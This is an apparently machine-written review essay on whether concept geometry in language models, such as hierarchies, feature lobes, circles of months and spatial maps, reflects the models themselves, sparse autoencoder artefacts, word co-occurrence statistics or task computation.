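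Readings close to 1 are well above that illustrative figure. But shuffling separates the forms of a word as well as the words of a category, so researchers cannot tell from this control how much of the result comes from repeated forms. They could find out by keeping all forms of a word on the same side of the split and moving them together in the shuffled control.

Similarity between siblings is harder to attribute to the method. If the words for "mammal" and "bird" were unrelated, the cosine between their vectors would typically have a magnitude of about 0.02 in 2,048 dimensions. The shuffle keeps any words that two siblings share, so an overlap between their lists would have raised the shuffled cosines too. A component common to all nouns could raise the cosine between every pair of concepts, but would not explain why concepts closer together in WordNet had higher cosines.

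A stricter shuffle would move vectors only within one branch of the hierarchy. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* uses both this shuffle and one across all the concepts to test whether a word's place in a tree matters, beyond which words the tree contains. Adding the stricter shuffle to the sibling comparison would be useful, because general similarity among animal words could raise the cosines between siblings even if the vectors don't reflect the finer levels of the hierarchy.

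The evidence is stronger for shared components than for orthogonal refinements. Nested lists of meaningless vectors also produce exact right angles, and almost any set of vectors forms a simplex, so neither result alone is strong evidence for the hierarchical view. Results for held-out words and siblings are better evidence that related concepts overlap in Gemma, but the same overlap could occur if similar words formed clusters within larger clusters, with no right angles between the levels.

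## Whether clusters of autoencoder features come from the model or the method

Sparse autoencoders provide evidence of clustering that doesn't depend on anyone's word lists. Related features lie near each other in the feature maps that Bricken and colleagues published. In their best-known example of feature splitting, a dictionary of 512 entries had one feature for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text), while a dictionary of 4,096 had three, each for a more specific aspect of base64.

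These three features could form a cluster for two reasons. The model may contain three neighbouring directions, which the small dictionary had to merge into one. Or the model may represent "base64" and a few other properties separately, in which case the cluster is a product of the SAE, because the larger dictionary gives each common combination its own entry. Anthropic's researchers left the question open in a January 2024 update on the Transformer Circuits Thread. They wrote that they kept finding interpretable features but no clear evidence that these were the "true features".

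### Parallelograms, lobes and an uneven spectrum

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, looked for structure at three scales in SAEs for the language model Gemma-2-2B. At the smallest scale, they looked for the parallelograms that word analogies such as man–woman and king–queen should form. They grouped similar differences between SAE decoder directions, expecting each group to correspond to a relation such as country to capital, but found mostly noise.

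They then examined the model's own activations for word pairs with known relations, such as Austria–Vienna and Switzerland–Bern, which also made poor parallelograms. In the earliest layer, the differences varied most with word length, and "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words. The parallelograms became much clearer when the researchers removed such distractors with linear discriminant analysis, as Park and colleagues did for concept vectors.

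That improvement is weak evidence because the analysis used the relations as labels. If there are fewer difference vectors than dimensions (2,304 in this model), discriminant analysis can find a projection that shrinks every group to a point, even when the groups are arbitrary. Testing the projection on held-out word pairs would show how much of the improvement is real. Also, the clearer parallelograms are in the activations, so they are not evidence of parallelograms among SAE features.

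At the middle scale, Li and colleagues asked whether features that are active in the same passages have similar directions. They used one SAE from layer 12, with about 16,000 features, about 41 of which are active on a typical token. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which features were active in each block of 256 tokens. For each pair of features, they calculated the phi coefficient, which is the correlation between two yes-or-no variables. They grouped the features by this measure, without using their directions, and called the groups lobes. With two lobes, one was active mostly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split mainly into one for short messages and dialogue and one for long scientific papers.

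The lobes also occupy different regions of activation space. One test compared the lobes with a second grouping of the features, based on the cosines of their decoder directions. The agreement between the two groupings was 954 standard deviations above the level for shuffled labels. In another test, a classifier predicted a feature's lobe from its direction, with an accuracy 74 standard deviations above that for random directions.

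These figures show that the agreement is not due to chance, but they don't show how strong it is. With two lobes of equal size and 16,384 features, an agreement score of only about 0.06, on a scale where 1 means identical groupings, would be 954 standard deviations above chance. The lobes are also much coarser than the circle of weekdays in GPT-2, which may be why joint activity reveals the lobes but not the circle. The lobes resemble the word groups in Prieto and colleagues' autoencoders.

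Neither null model tests whether the SAE produces the lobes, because shuffling labels and using random directions both remove any relationship between a feature's direction and its activity. A stricter comparison would repeat the analysis with SAEs of different designs, or with an SAE trained on the activations of an untrained model.

At the largest scale, Li and colleagues measured how evenly the decoder directions spread over the space. They found that the variance along successive principal components falls roughly as a power law, with a slope of −0.47 in layer 12 but only −0.24 in layer 0 and −0.25 in layer 24. If the power law held exactly, the 100th component in layer 12 would have about 11% of the variance of the first, compared with about a third in the other two layers. For 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the 100th component would have about 90% of the variance of the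 first.

The spectrum declined more steeply for the decoder directions than for the model's activations, so the dictionary's uneven spectrum does not simply come from the activations. But the comparison is hard to interpret because common features dominate the activations, while each decoder direction counts once, however rarely its entry is active.

The researchers also found that the features are more clustered than a normal distribution with the same covariance, especially in the middle layers. This null model has the same uneven spectrum as the features. However, they calculated the normal distribution's entropy from a formula and estimated the features' entropy from distances between neighbours, so any error in the estimate would look like a difference in clustering. They could have checked for such an error by applying the same estimation method to random samples from the normal distribution.

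### Designs that isolate different concepts

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, argue that each SAE design suits only certain arrangements of concepts. In a ReLU SAE, for example, an entry is active at a point h in activation space when w·h + b is positive, where w and b are the entry's encoder weights and offset. The region where it is active is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so the entry can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others.

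A TopK SAE keeps only the k entries with the largest readings. If the offsets are zero, doubling h doubles every reading and leaves their ranking unchanged, so the active entries depend only on the angle of h. An entry can therefore isolate a concept only if the concept differs from the others in angle. Because k is fixed, the SAE also uses the same number of entries for a concept that varies in five dimensions as for one that varies in fifty.

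For example, suppose four concepts are small clusters in a plane, at (4, 0), (0, 4), (−4, −4) and (1, 1). No ReLU entry can isolate the cluster at (1, 1), because it lies inside the triangle formed by the other three. A TopK SAE with k = 1 can isolate it with an entry in the direction (1, 1). But if there were another cluster at (4, 4), that entry would be active on it too.

Hindupur and colleagues tested this on artificial clusters at different distances from the origin in two dimensions. They scored entries by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for perfect detection. ReLU SAEs scored 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate, but never more than 0.5 on one that it could not. TopK SAEs scored similarly on both, and not especially well on either. In another experiment, five clusters varied in 6 to 126 dimensions. TopK SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only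 when k was larger than its number of dimensions, while ReLU SAEs adjusted the number of active entries.

A third design, SpaDE, scored 1 on both clusters in the plane. Its entries respond to the distance from stored points, and their strengths must add up to 1. SpaDE thus treats concepts more like points than directions, a distinction that Bhalla and colleagues also draw. The researchers designed SpaDE to handle the properties they were testing, so its success is less informative than the other designs' failures.

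The SAE's design also affected which entries were active together. On activations from the image model DINOv2, entries for different image classes were often active together in ReLU and TopK SAEs, but in SpaDE only certain pairs seemed to be. Lobes based on joint activity could therefore change with the choice of SAE. These experiments don't establish that decoder angles would change too. Clusters in which only one concept is present at a time are also much simpler than activations that combine many features.

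### Combinations instead of factors

Even when a model represents separate factors along separate directions, the penalty on an SAE's strengths can favour a dictionary of combinations. Suppose each input shows one colour, red or blue, and one shape, a circle or a square. The model represents these four features along orthogonal directions of length 1, always with strength 1. A dictionary with one entry per factor needs two entries for a red circle, and their strengths add up to 2. A dictionary with one entry per combination needs only "red circle", whose direction is

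(red + circle)/√2,

with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the input exactly, but the combinations have a lower penalty.

The combinations also differ in geometry from the model's own four directions, which are all orthogonal. "Red circle" has a cosine of 0.5 with "red square" and with "blue circle", and 0 with "blue square", so the four entries form a ring. A researcher who saw only the dictionary might conclude that the model arranges coloured shapes in a cycle.

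This isn't clearly a mistake by the SAE, because if a colour and a shape always appear together at equal strength, nothing in the activations identifies "red" as a separate feature. In a harder test, the two strengths, a and b, vary independently between 0 and 1. In a toy model with only two dimensions, red and blue point in opposite directions along one axis, and circle and square point in opposite directions along the other. The factor dictionary then has a penalty of a + b, which averages 1. The combinations lie along the diagonals and have a penalty of √2 times the larger of a and b, which is still slightly lower on average, at about 0.94. Small SAEs trained on such data almost always learn the combinations.

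When an input contains only a colour of strength a, the sparsity penalty is a with the factor dictionary and √2·a with the combinations. By this calculation, the factor dictionary has the lower overall penalty once more than about 22% of inputs contain a single feature. In experiments where 75% did, SAEs found the factors more often but not reliably, so training does not always reach the dictionary with the lowest penalty. Adding a penalty on similar decoder directions did not help in these toy models. SAEs have recovered the true features in some larger toy models, so the example shows that this error can happen but not how common it is in language models.

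### Feature absorption and parent–child angles

A hierarchy creates a similar incentive, because a narrow concept never appears without the broader one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A is for Absorption*, using features for the first letters of words. Suppose an SAE has one entry for "starts with L" and another for the word "lion". If the "lion" entry's direction includes the "starts with L" direction, the broader entry can stay inactive on that word without making the reconstruction worse. When this happens, which is called feature absorption, the broader entry seems to detect words starting with L but misses some of them.

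Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs. They also counted a letter as split if two entries detected it much better than one did. By this measure L was split but N was not, and splitting was more frequent in sparser SAEs. More training data doesn't seem to solve the problem of absorption. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens often had less absorption than ones trained on 500 million.

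Absorption changes the angle between the directions of a parent feature and its child. Suppose the model represents "animal" as a vector a and "dog" as a + r, where a and r are orthogonal unit vectors. An SAE without absorption could have the decoder directions a and r, with a cosine of 0. With complete absorption, the "dog" entry has the direction (a + r)/√2, and its cosine with "animal" is 0.71. If the model represents "cat" as a + s, where s is a unit vector orthogonal to both a and r, the absorbed "dog" and "cat" entries have a cosine of 0.5.

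The same model can therefore appear to have orthogonal concepts or strongly overlapping ones, depending on how the SAE divides concepts among its features. The hierarchical view requires "animal" to be orthogonal to "dog" minus "animal", and neither dictionary meets this requirement. The model's own vectors meet it exactly, but the decoder directions give a cosine of −0.38 with absorption and −0.71 without it. This is partly because decoder directions have length 1, while the hierarchical view requires the vector for "dog" to be longer than the one for "animal".

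Absorption could also contribute to the lobes. If all activations on code share a component, every entry that is active only on code can include some of it. The resulting overlap would reflect something real in the model, but the amount of overlap would depend on the SAE's width and sparsity.

### Training the same SAE again

If clusters came from accidents of SAE training, they should change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start. Repeating it cannot rule out absorption or combinations, however, because the same penalty could produce the same distortion every time.

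Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, in the same order, and changed only the initial weights. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a decoder direction whose cosine similarity with the feature's was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. When they trained SAEs on activations from a randomly initialised GPT-2 instead, the share of stable features fell sharply.

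Removing stable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The larger number was meant to compensate for the lower activity of unstable features. Unstable features more often responded to surface details such as fragments of words. Longer training reduced their share, but about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Changing the SAE design had a larger effect. In ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty, fewer than 1% of features were unstable, but these SAEs explained only 83–86% of the variance, compared with 89% for the main TopK design.

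Gerasimov and colleagues argue that unstable features often describe the same region of activation space with different directions. In an artificial test with 32 dimensions, they placed 80 features in general directions and 20 in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The exact directions found within the plane therefore depend on the run, even though the plane itself is present in the data.

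In GPT-2, the unstable features of one SAE lay largely in the same subspace as those of another. This is weaker evidence than the artificial test, because the unstable features effectively spanned about 60% of the dimensions of the full space. A random subspace of that size would capture 60% of the variance of unrelated vectors on average.

Similarity also depends on the amount of training data. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens, and counted two features as a match if the cosine was above 0.7 for both their encoder and decoder directions. For one TopK variant, only 2% of features matched after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although its reconstructions were already close to the reference. They varied the data but not the random seed. In two of their three example pairs, the matching features had the same position in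 both dictionaries, which suggests that the SAEs started from the same weights. SAEs that started from independent weights might have fewer matches.

### Matching directions with different effects

Features with similar directions can have different effects on a model's output. Karl Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in image models, using three combinations of model, layer and dictionary size, with five SAEs for each. Li paired each sampled feature with its match in another SAE, removed each feature's contribution separately, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the change caused by removing the sampled feature. The pass rate was 12% in layer 6 of DINOv2, 41% in layer 11 of SigLIP, and 70% in layer 11 of DINOv2 with a smaller dictionary.

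As a control, Li made copies of the SAEs that kept every decoder direction but moved the encoder weights from one entry to another. Each copied direction matched its original with a cosine of 1, but the entries responded to different inputs, and none of the 640 pairs passed. Such a copy has the same Gram matrix as the original, and so the same clusters, rings and spectrum. Decoder geometry alone therefore can't establish that two SAEs contain the same working features. The opposite control, in which the decoder directions were random and only the encoder learned, also produced no passes among 3,200 pairs in any of the three settings.

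A formula from the same paper shows how similar two features have to be. Let c be the cosine between their decoder directions, ρ the cosine between their strengths across tokens, and r the ratio of their overall strengths. The relative error at the layer where the researcher removes them is

1 + r² − 2rcρ.

Even with the best value of r, the error is 1 − c²ρ². A pair passes only if its error is at most 0.25, so cρ must be at least 0.87. A pair with a cosine c of 0.7, which would count as a match in Gerasimov and colleagues' study, has an error of at least 0.51 and fails the test. The test at this layer agreed with the test at the output for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Counting matches at 0.7 therefore overstates how many features are interchangeable.

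Li's results also limit how far unstable features can be explained as different descriptions of the same subspace. If a feature in one SAE corresponded to a weighted sum of features in another, removing either one should have the same effect. Li fitted such sums using all the features of the other SAE, but at most 11 of the 544 to 2,048 pairs without a close match in each setting passed this test. Two SAEs can therefore span the same subspace and still divide it into features that respond to different inputs.

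These SAEs learned from only 4,000 images, or about a million distinct tokens at most, so more data might raise the pass rates. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations, reports a different kind of stability. Matched features from different SAE runs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35, but a measure of how localised the causal effects were stayed stable when the researchers retrained the networks. So a summary of where effects occur can be repeatable even when the individual features are not.

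### Geometry shared without a dictionary

A more direct way to rule out the SAE is to compare vectors that belong to the models themselves. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) did this in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, using token embeddings, the vectors a language model assigns to the items in its vocabulary. They compared models of different sizes within the GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. For each model, they calculated the cosines between the embeddings of all pairs of the same 20,000 tokens, then measured how strongly these cosines correlated between models. Because the comparison uses only the cosines, it works even when the models have different numbers of dimensions.

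The correlations were high for GPT-2 and most of Llama 3, but low for the Gemma 2 models. The larger Llama 3 models have separate vectors for reading and predicting tokens, and only the predicting vectors showed the shared pattern. A more local comparison gave more consistent results. When each token's vector was written as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours, most tokens had similar weights in different models, including in Gemma 2. Neighbourhoods can therefore be similar even when the overall pattern of cosines is not.

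Lee, Weber and colleagues also used the shared geometry to transfer steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to its activations, from one model to another. They fitted a linear map between the two models' prediction vectors and applied it to the steering vectors. Vectors for behaviours such as refusal and sycophancy usually had similar effects in the new model. This links the arrangement of tokens to directions in earlier layers, but it doesn't show that the later layers use the angles between features.

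The models in each family share a vocabulary and probably much of their training data, so they are not fully independent. The correlations between Llama 3 base models and their instruction-tuned versions are close to 1, but this is weak evidence of a general pattern because tuning starts from the base model's weights. The comparison also covers only tokens, which are much easier to match between models than the abstract features that SAEs find in middle layers.

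Related items have similar vectors even when no SAE is used, but the SAE affects how many child features a parent splits into, the angle between parent and child, and the exact cosines among unstable features. Many individual SAE features recur across training runs, but this does not show that they are the model's basic units. The evidence that the lobes reflect the model is mixed, because they match broad differences between kinds of text but come from a single SAE. Researchers could test the lobes without an SAE by checking whether the model's average activations on code, dialogue and scientific papers differ along the same directions.

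## Whether text statistics or computation produces the geometry

Related words may have similar vectors because of the training text. If "January" often appears near "February", a network that compresses the text's statistics will give the two words similar vectors, whether or not later layers depend on the similarity. The similarity may also come from the computation the network performs. A network that has to add months may arrange them in a circle because a circle makes the addition easy.

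If text statistics are enough to produce the geometry, the same shapes should appear in a model that only compresses word counts. If computation is enough, shapes that suit a task should appear even when the inputs are statistically unrelated. Researchers have confirmed both predictions in small models, so the dispute is about which cause produces the geometry in language models.

### How word2vec compresses co-occurrence

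The simplest test case is word2vec, a 2013 method that learns one vector per word purely from which words appear near each other. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that a pair of nearby words consists of words i and j, and let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i. If the words were unrelated, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The pointwise mutual information, log(Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ)), is therefore zero for unrelated words and positive for words that appear together more often than chance. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that one version of word2vec in effect fits the inner products between its vectors to this quantity minus a constant.

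Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, use a closely related measure,

Mᵢⱼ = 2(Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ),

which always lies between −2 and 2. Two words that appear together three times as often as chance predicts have a value of 1. Training word2vec is then approximately the same as finding the matrix W, with one row per word, that minimises

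‖WWᵀ − M‖².

WWᵀ contains the inner products of the word vectors, and training pushes each one towards the normalised co-occurrence of the two words, which is an entry of the matrix M. With fewer dimensions than words, the inner products cannot match all of M. The best solution keeps the eigenvectors of M with the largest positive eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every word, and multiplying these numbers by the square root of the eigenvalue gives one coordinate of the word vectors. The vectors therefore vary most along the coordinates with the largest eigenvalues.

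This is an approximation in two respects. First, standard word2vec learns separate vectors for words and their contexts, so it has the same freedom to change coordinates as the last step of a language model. Karkada and colleagues remove this freedom by assuming a particular starting point for training. Second, about half of the nonzero eigenvalues of M are negative for Wikipedia, and a Gram matrix cannot have negative eigenvalues.

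### A taxonomy from coarse to fine

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Andres Nava and Matthieu Wyart apply this result to the WordNet hierarchy. They counted which nouns appear within 16 words of each other in English Wikipedia, after removing words outside their vocabulary. On average, normalised co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps d between two words in the hierarchy:

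f(d) = 1.967 · exp(−1.235d).

For example, a flower and a tree are both plants, and a bird and a fish are both animals. Siblings such as "flower" and "tree" are two steps apart, and cousins such as "flower" and "bird" are four steps apart. Dropping the constant 1.967 gives each word an inner product of 1 with itself. Siblings then have an overlap of s = exp(−2.47), about 0.085, and cousins have an overlap of c = exp(−4.94), about 0.007. The eigenvectors of the resulting four-by-four table of overlaps are simple patterns.

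| Pattern over flower, tree, bird, fish | Eigenvalue | Distinction |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 + s + 2c = 1.099 | None: the part all four share |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 1 + s − 2c = 1.070 | Plants against animals |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1) | 1 − s = 0.915 | Flower against tree, and bird against fish |

The broad distinction has a larger eigenvalue than the narrow ones because siblings have the same sign in it, so their similarity adds to the eigenvalue. The plant–animal pattern has eigenvalue 1 + s − 2c, while the flower–tree pattern, in which the siblings have opposite signs, has eigenvalue 1 − s. Vectors with only two dimensions would keep the first two patterns, so "flower" and "tree" would have identical vectors while plants and animals remained distinct.

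These eigenvalues are close together, and four unrelated words would have an eigenvalue of 1 for every pattern, so a small fluctuation in the counts could mix the shared part with the plant–animal distinction. The order is clearer when the category words "organism", "plant" and "animal" are included. With the same rate of decay, the corresponding eigenvalues are then about 1.77, 1.38 and 0.92.

Nava and Wyart prove the general result for binary trees in which all branches have the same depth. Swapping the two branches below any word leaves all distances unchanged, so each eigenvector can be chosen either to depend only on depth or to contrast the two branches below a single word. If co-occurrence is positive and falls with distance, the leading contrast in a taller subtree has an eigenvalue at least as large as that of the leading contrast in a shorter one. The principal components therefore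 separate broad branches before narrow ones. This ordering also holds when every word has k branches, for a fixed k > 2, but only approximately for an irregular hierarchy like WordNet.

### Sampled trees in word2vec and Gemma

To test the theory on more than one example, Nava and Wyart sampled 15-word trees from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each of 21 root concepts. For each tree, they compared the leading k eigenvectors of the theoretical Gram matrix with those of the real word vectors' Gram matrix. The score is the overlap between the two k-dimensional subspaces, which is 1 for identical subspaces and averages k/15 for random ones. Comparing individual eigenvectors would be unreliable because when two have equal eigenvalues, as the flower–tree and bird–fish patterns do, any linear combination of them is an equally valid eigenvector.

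Both the word2vec vectors and the whitened unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B matched the theory substantially better than vectors with shuffled labels. They also matched it better than vectors with labels shuffled only within each tree, a stricter test, so the match depends on each word's place in the hierarchy. With seven-word trees, which allow 144 root concepts, the match was better than with the within-tree shuffle for most roots.

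The word2vec result is partly a consistency check. Nava and Wyart computed those vectors directly from M and fitted the decay curve to averages of M, so the agreement mainly shows that the averages describe individual trees well. Gemma's vectors are a stronger test because they come from training on next-word prediction. But a network that sorted concepts into a taxonomy for functional reasons could also separate plants from animals before separating flowers from trees. Agreement with the theory is evidence that text statistics are enough to produce the pattern, but not that they caused it in Gemma.

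The match was much weaker for activations from the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Nava and Wyart gave the models each term on its own and did not search for the best layer, so the result may understate the hierarchy inside these models. Still, their strongest evidence comes from the last step of the model, where the vectors are tied most directly to individual words.

### Orthogonality from co-occurrence alone

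Park and colleagues argue that "animal" should be orthogonal to the refinement "bird minus animal" so that a model can change one concept without disturbing the other. Nava and Wyart repeated Park and colleagues' measurement on artificial vectors computed only from the fitted decay curve. As in Gemma, the cosines between parents and refinements clustered near zero, though with more spread, while randomly chosen parents gave values far from zero. Nava and Wyart conclude that approximate orthogonality is not necessarily evidence of a mechanism specific to hierarchies.

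That conclusion is sound, but the test is easy to pass, because nested word lists produce right angles even for meaningless vectors, and using separate word samples mostly tests for a shared component. In the seven-word tree, if the "animal" vector is the average of the vectors for "animal", "bird" and "fish", its cosine with "bird minus animal" is −0.04.

The artificial vectors also contain the hierarchy by construction, because their inner products are a function of WordNet distance. Only the shape of the decay curve comes from text. A stronger demonstration would apply the same measurement to word2vec vectors computed from the actual counts, including their fluctuations.

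### Circles, curves and maps

Karkada and colleagues derive other shapes from a different pattern in the same kind of table. They assume that the normalised co-occurrence of two months depends only on the time between them, so it is the same for January and March as for June and August. They call this translation symmetry.

Four seasons are enough to show the effect. Suppose the normalised co-occurrence is 1 for a season with itself, 0.3 for neighbouring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones. With the seasons ordered winter, spring, summer, autumn, the shared pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) has an eigenvalue of 1.7, the patterns (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) both have 0.9, and (1, −1, 1, −1) has 0.5. PCA removes the shared pattern, and the two patterns with the next-highest eigenvalue place the seasons at the corners of a square in calendar order. The taxonomy of plants and animals also has four words,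 but its high co-occurrence values link two separate pairs instead of forming a ring.

With more points on the cycle, the patterns become sine and cosine waves and the square becomes a circle. Karkada and colleagues found that the co-occurrence of months falls approximately exponentially with the time between them. The slowest wave, which completes one cycle per year, therefore has the largest amplitude, so a plot of the first two components shows a circle. The faster waves add ripples in further dimensions.

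Years do not wrap around, so the theory predicts an open, rippled curve. Word vectors trained on Wikipedia followed this curve for the years 1700 to 2020, except for kinks around the two world wars, where Wikipedia's many articles about the wars disturb the symmetry. Such kinks in a language model would help identify the cause of the curve, because the need to calculate with dates would not obviously produce them on its own.

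The months and years in Gemma 2 2B also had the predicted general shapes. However, years that shared their last digits, such as 1735 and 1835, had similar activations because the model processes each digit separately. Translation symmetry predicts equal steps between years, but Modell and colleagues found that recent years were further apart than earlier ones in GPT-2, so the symmetry is at best approximate for historical time.

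For maps, Karkada and colleagues assumed that the co-occurrence of two US states depends on the distance between their centres. Under this assumption, the leading patterns vary slowly across the country. These predicted patterns resembled those in word vectors, a text-embedding model and Gemma 2 2B, after the researchers left out Gemma's first pattern, which reflected the number of tokens in each state's name. The researchers chose the theoretical map's two parameters by eye and compared the patterns visually, so this is weaker evidence than the curves for months and years.

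### Removing the months from each other's company

Karkada and colleagues set every month–month entry of M to zero in a table of 25,000 words, as though the months appeared together exactly as often as chance predicts. The resulting 1,000-dimensional vectors still placed the months in a circle in the correct order, which suggests that the circle does not come only from months appearing near each other.

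Information about the order of the months survives because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" appears more often near "August", so months that appear near similar words get similar vectors. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. In the paper's model, the eigenvalues for the seasonal patterns grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, so changing the 144 entries for pairs of months has almost no effect when there are many seasonal words.

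"May" is also a verb, which distorted its position in these word vectors so much that the researchers excluded it when computing the principal components. In the language model Gemma, when the prompt made clear that "May" was a month, the months' arrangement became more circular from layer to layer. A theory of fixed word vectors cannot explain that change. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) makes the same point about co-occurrence theories in general. It also reports that the average effect of attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in a text, correlates strongly with co-occurrence. Text statistics could therefore influence both the initial geometry and how layers change it.

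### Decoding a map from word vectors

Fixed word vectors contain some of the same information about places and dates as a language model, so finding a map inside the model may not show that it has built a representation of the world. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) used linear probes to decode the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures from Llama 2. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the analysis with fixed word vectors, representing each name by the average vector of its words. These vectors explained 50–59% of the variance in place coordinates and 42–57% of the variance in year of death, on about 7,000 held-out names in each case.

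Llama 2 did better, at around 90%. Most of its advantage came from placing people in the right century and places in the right country. Within a century or country, every representation ordered the people or places poorly. Ambiguous names also explain part of the difference, since an average of word vectors cannot distinguish two places called Springfield. When Barenholtz instead used a fixed vector for each Wikipedia article, the results matched those of Llama-2-7B on year of death and those of a smaller model, Pythia-2.8B, on coordinates.

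Fixed associations between words are therefore enough to produce a fairly accurate map. A successful probe alone does not show that a model computes with locations, though the comparison does not rule this out.

### Circles and maps without correlated inputs

Prieto and colleagues argue that co-occurrence cannot be the only cause of these shapes, even though it explains the circle of months in their autoencoders. They distinguish two kinds of feature. A presence-coding feature indicates whether a condition holds, such as a token being the word "cat", and a linear classifier can detect it. A value-coding feature is a number, such as a longitude, that a weighted sum of the activations can recover.

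Presence-coding doesn't require "January" to be near "February", so a circle of such features has to come from correlations and a limited number of dimensions. With value-coding, the shape follows from the values. If a network represents longitude and latitude along two perpendicular directions, plotting cities on those directions produces a map. The map appears even though the two directions don't overlap, and even if the network has plenty of dimensions.

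To produce such features, the researchers trained two small networks. One added pairs of integers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, which means that the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. The network learned a 100-dimensional vector for each integer and passed the two vectors through three hidden layers. A circle suits this task. If integer a is at the angle 2πka/113, for some whole number k, adding two angles gives the angle of the sum and handles the return to 0 automatically. The network can do this using sines and cosines, because

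cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

The other network received two of the 1,000 most populous US cities and had to output which of eight compass directions led from one to the other (north-west from Denver to Seattle, for example). Subtracting coordinates solves this task. Each pair of inputs appeared only once across the training and validation data, so no two cities or integers were correlated as inputs.

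Both networks nevertheless developed the expected shapes. The integers formed circles along the sine and cosine directions. A linear probe fitted on some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98. Prieto and colleagues then replaced parts of the learned vectors with constant values and measured the accuracy.

| Part of the vectors left intact | Modular addition | City directions |
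|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 97.94% |
| Only the value-coding subspace | 93.99% | 93.16% |
| Everything except the value-coding subspace | 3.11% | 22.43% |

These networks depend on the circle and the map. Most of their accuracy depends on the value-coding subspace, which contains less than a tenth of the dimensions. Without it, accuracy on modular addition falls close to the 0.9% expected from guessing, and accuracy on city directions falls to about ten percentage points above the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight answers.

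The circle in modular addition, however, is a clearer case than the city map of a shape that comes from the computation. Uncorrelated inputs can still be correlated with the answers. Seattle is north-west of almost every other large city, so a table of how often each city appears with each answer already contains a rough map, and the model's map could come partly from these counts. In modular addition, each integer appears equally often with every answer when all pairs are included, so only the two integers together carry information about the answer.

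### Numbers in ordinary text and in arithmetic

Changing the training data can separate the causes more directly than examining a finished network. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this for the numbers 0 to 999 in *Convergent Evolution*, training models with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of text. They looked for patterns that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, and tested whether a linear probe could recover a number's remainder after division, such as its last digit, which is the remainder after dividing by 10.

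Repeating patterns alone were weak evidence, because they appeared in every model trained on text and even in a plain list of how often each number occurs. The probe could also recover a number's last digit from a transformer's vectors, scoring 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, had a stronger repeating pattern after training on the same text, but the probe scored at chance on its vectors. The LSTM's pattern lay along directions in which numbers with the same last digit also varied widely.

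The researchers then replaced every number in the text with one drawn at random according to its overall frequency. The repeating patterns remained, but the transformer's probe scores fell to chance. Moving sequences of numbers into unrelated passages lowered the scores substantially, and limiting each training sequence to two numbers weakened the results for last digits. The usable structure therefore depended on which words and numbers appeared together, though the LSTM results show that the architecture also affects the geometry.

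Models trained only on addition can also develop similar structure. When numbers were long enough to need several tokens, the model had to compute each token of the answer modulo 1000, and it developed circular representations. When every number fitted in one token, the model could solve the task in several ways, and its geometry depended on the training algorithm. Fu and colleagues found that either text statistics or a computational task can produce similar geometry, so it is risky to infer the cause from the shape.

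Geometry can also be temporary. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) starts from the fact that long passages of text rarely repeat, so repetition alone seldom gives two contexts the same next words. Theory predicts that when each context has a single answer and all answers are equally common, training will eventually push contexts with different answers equally far apart, whatever they mean. In one experiment, transformers learned to map 800 unique contexts to eight answers, such as "red circle" and "red square". Early in training, contexts whose answers shared a colour or shape had similar representations. With enough training, this structure weakened and the larger models approached equal spacing.

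This shows that semantic geometry does not require two whole contexts to share an answer. Some co-occurrence remained, however, because individual tokens still shared answers. For example, "dark red" and "light red" both appeared with "red circle" and "red square". The experiment also repeated the same data for up to 10,000 rounds, whereas language models usually train on most of their text only once or a few times, so they may never reach the stage where the structure fades.

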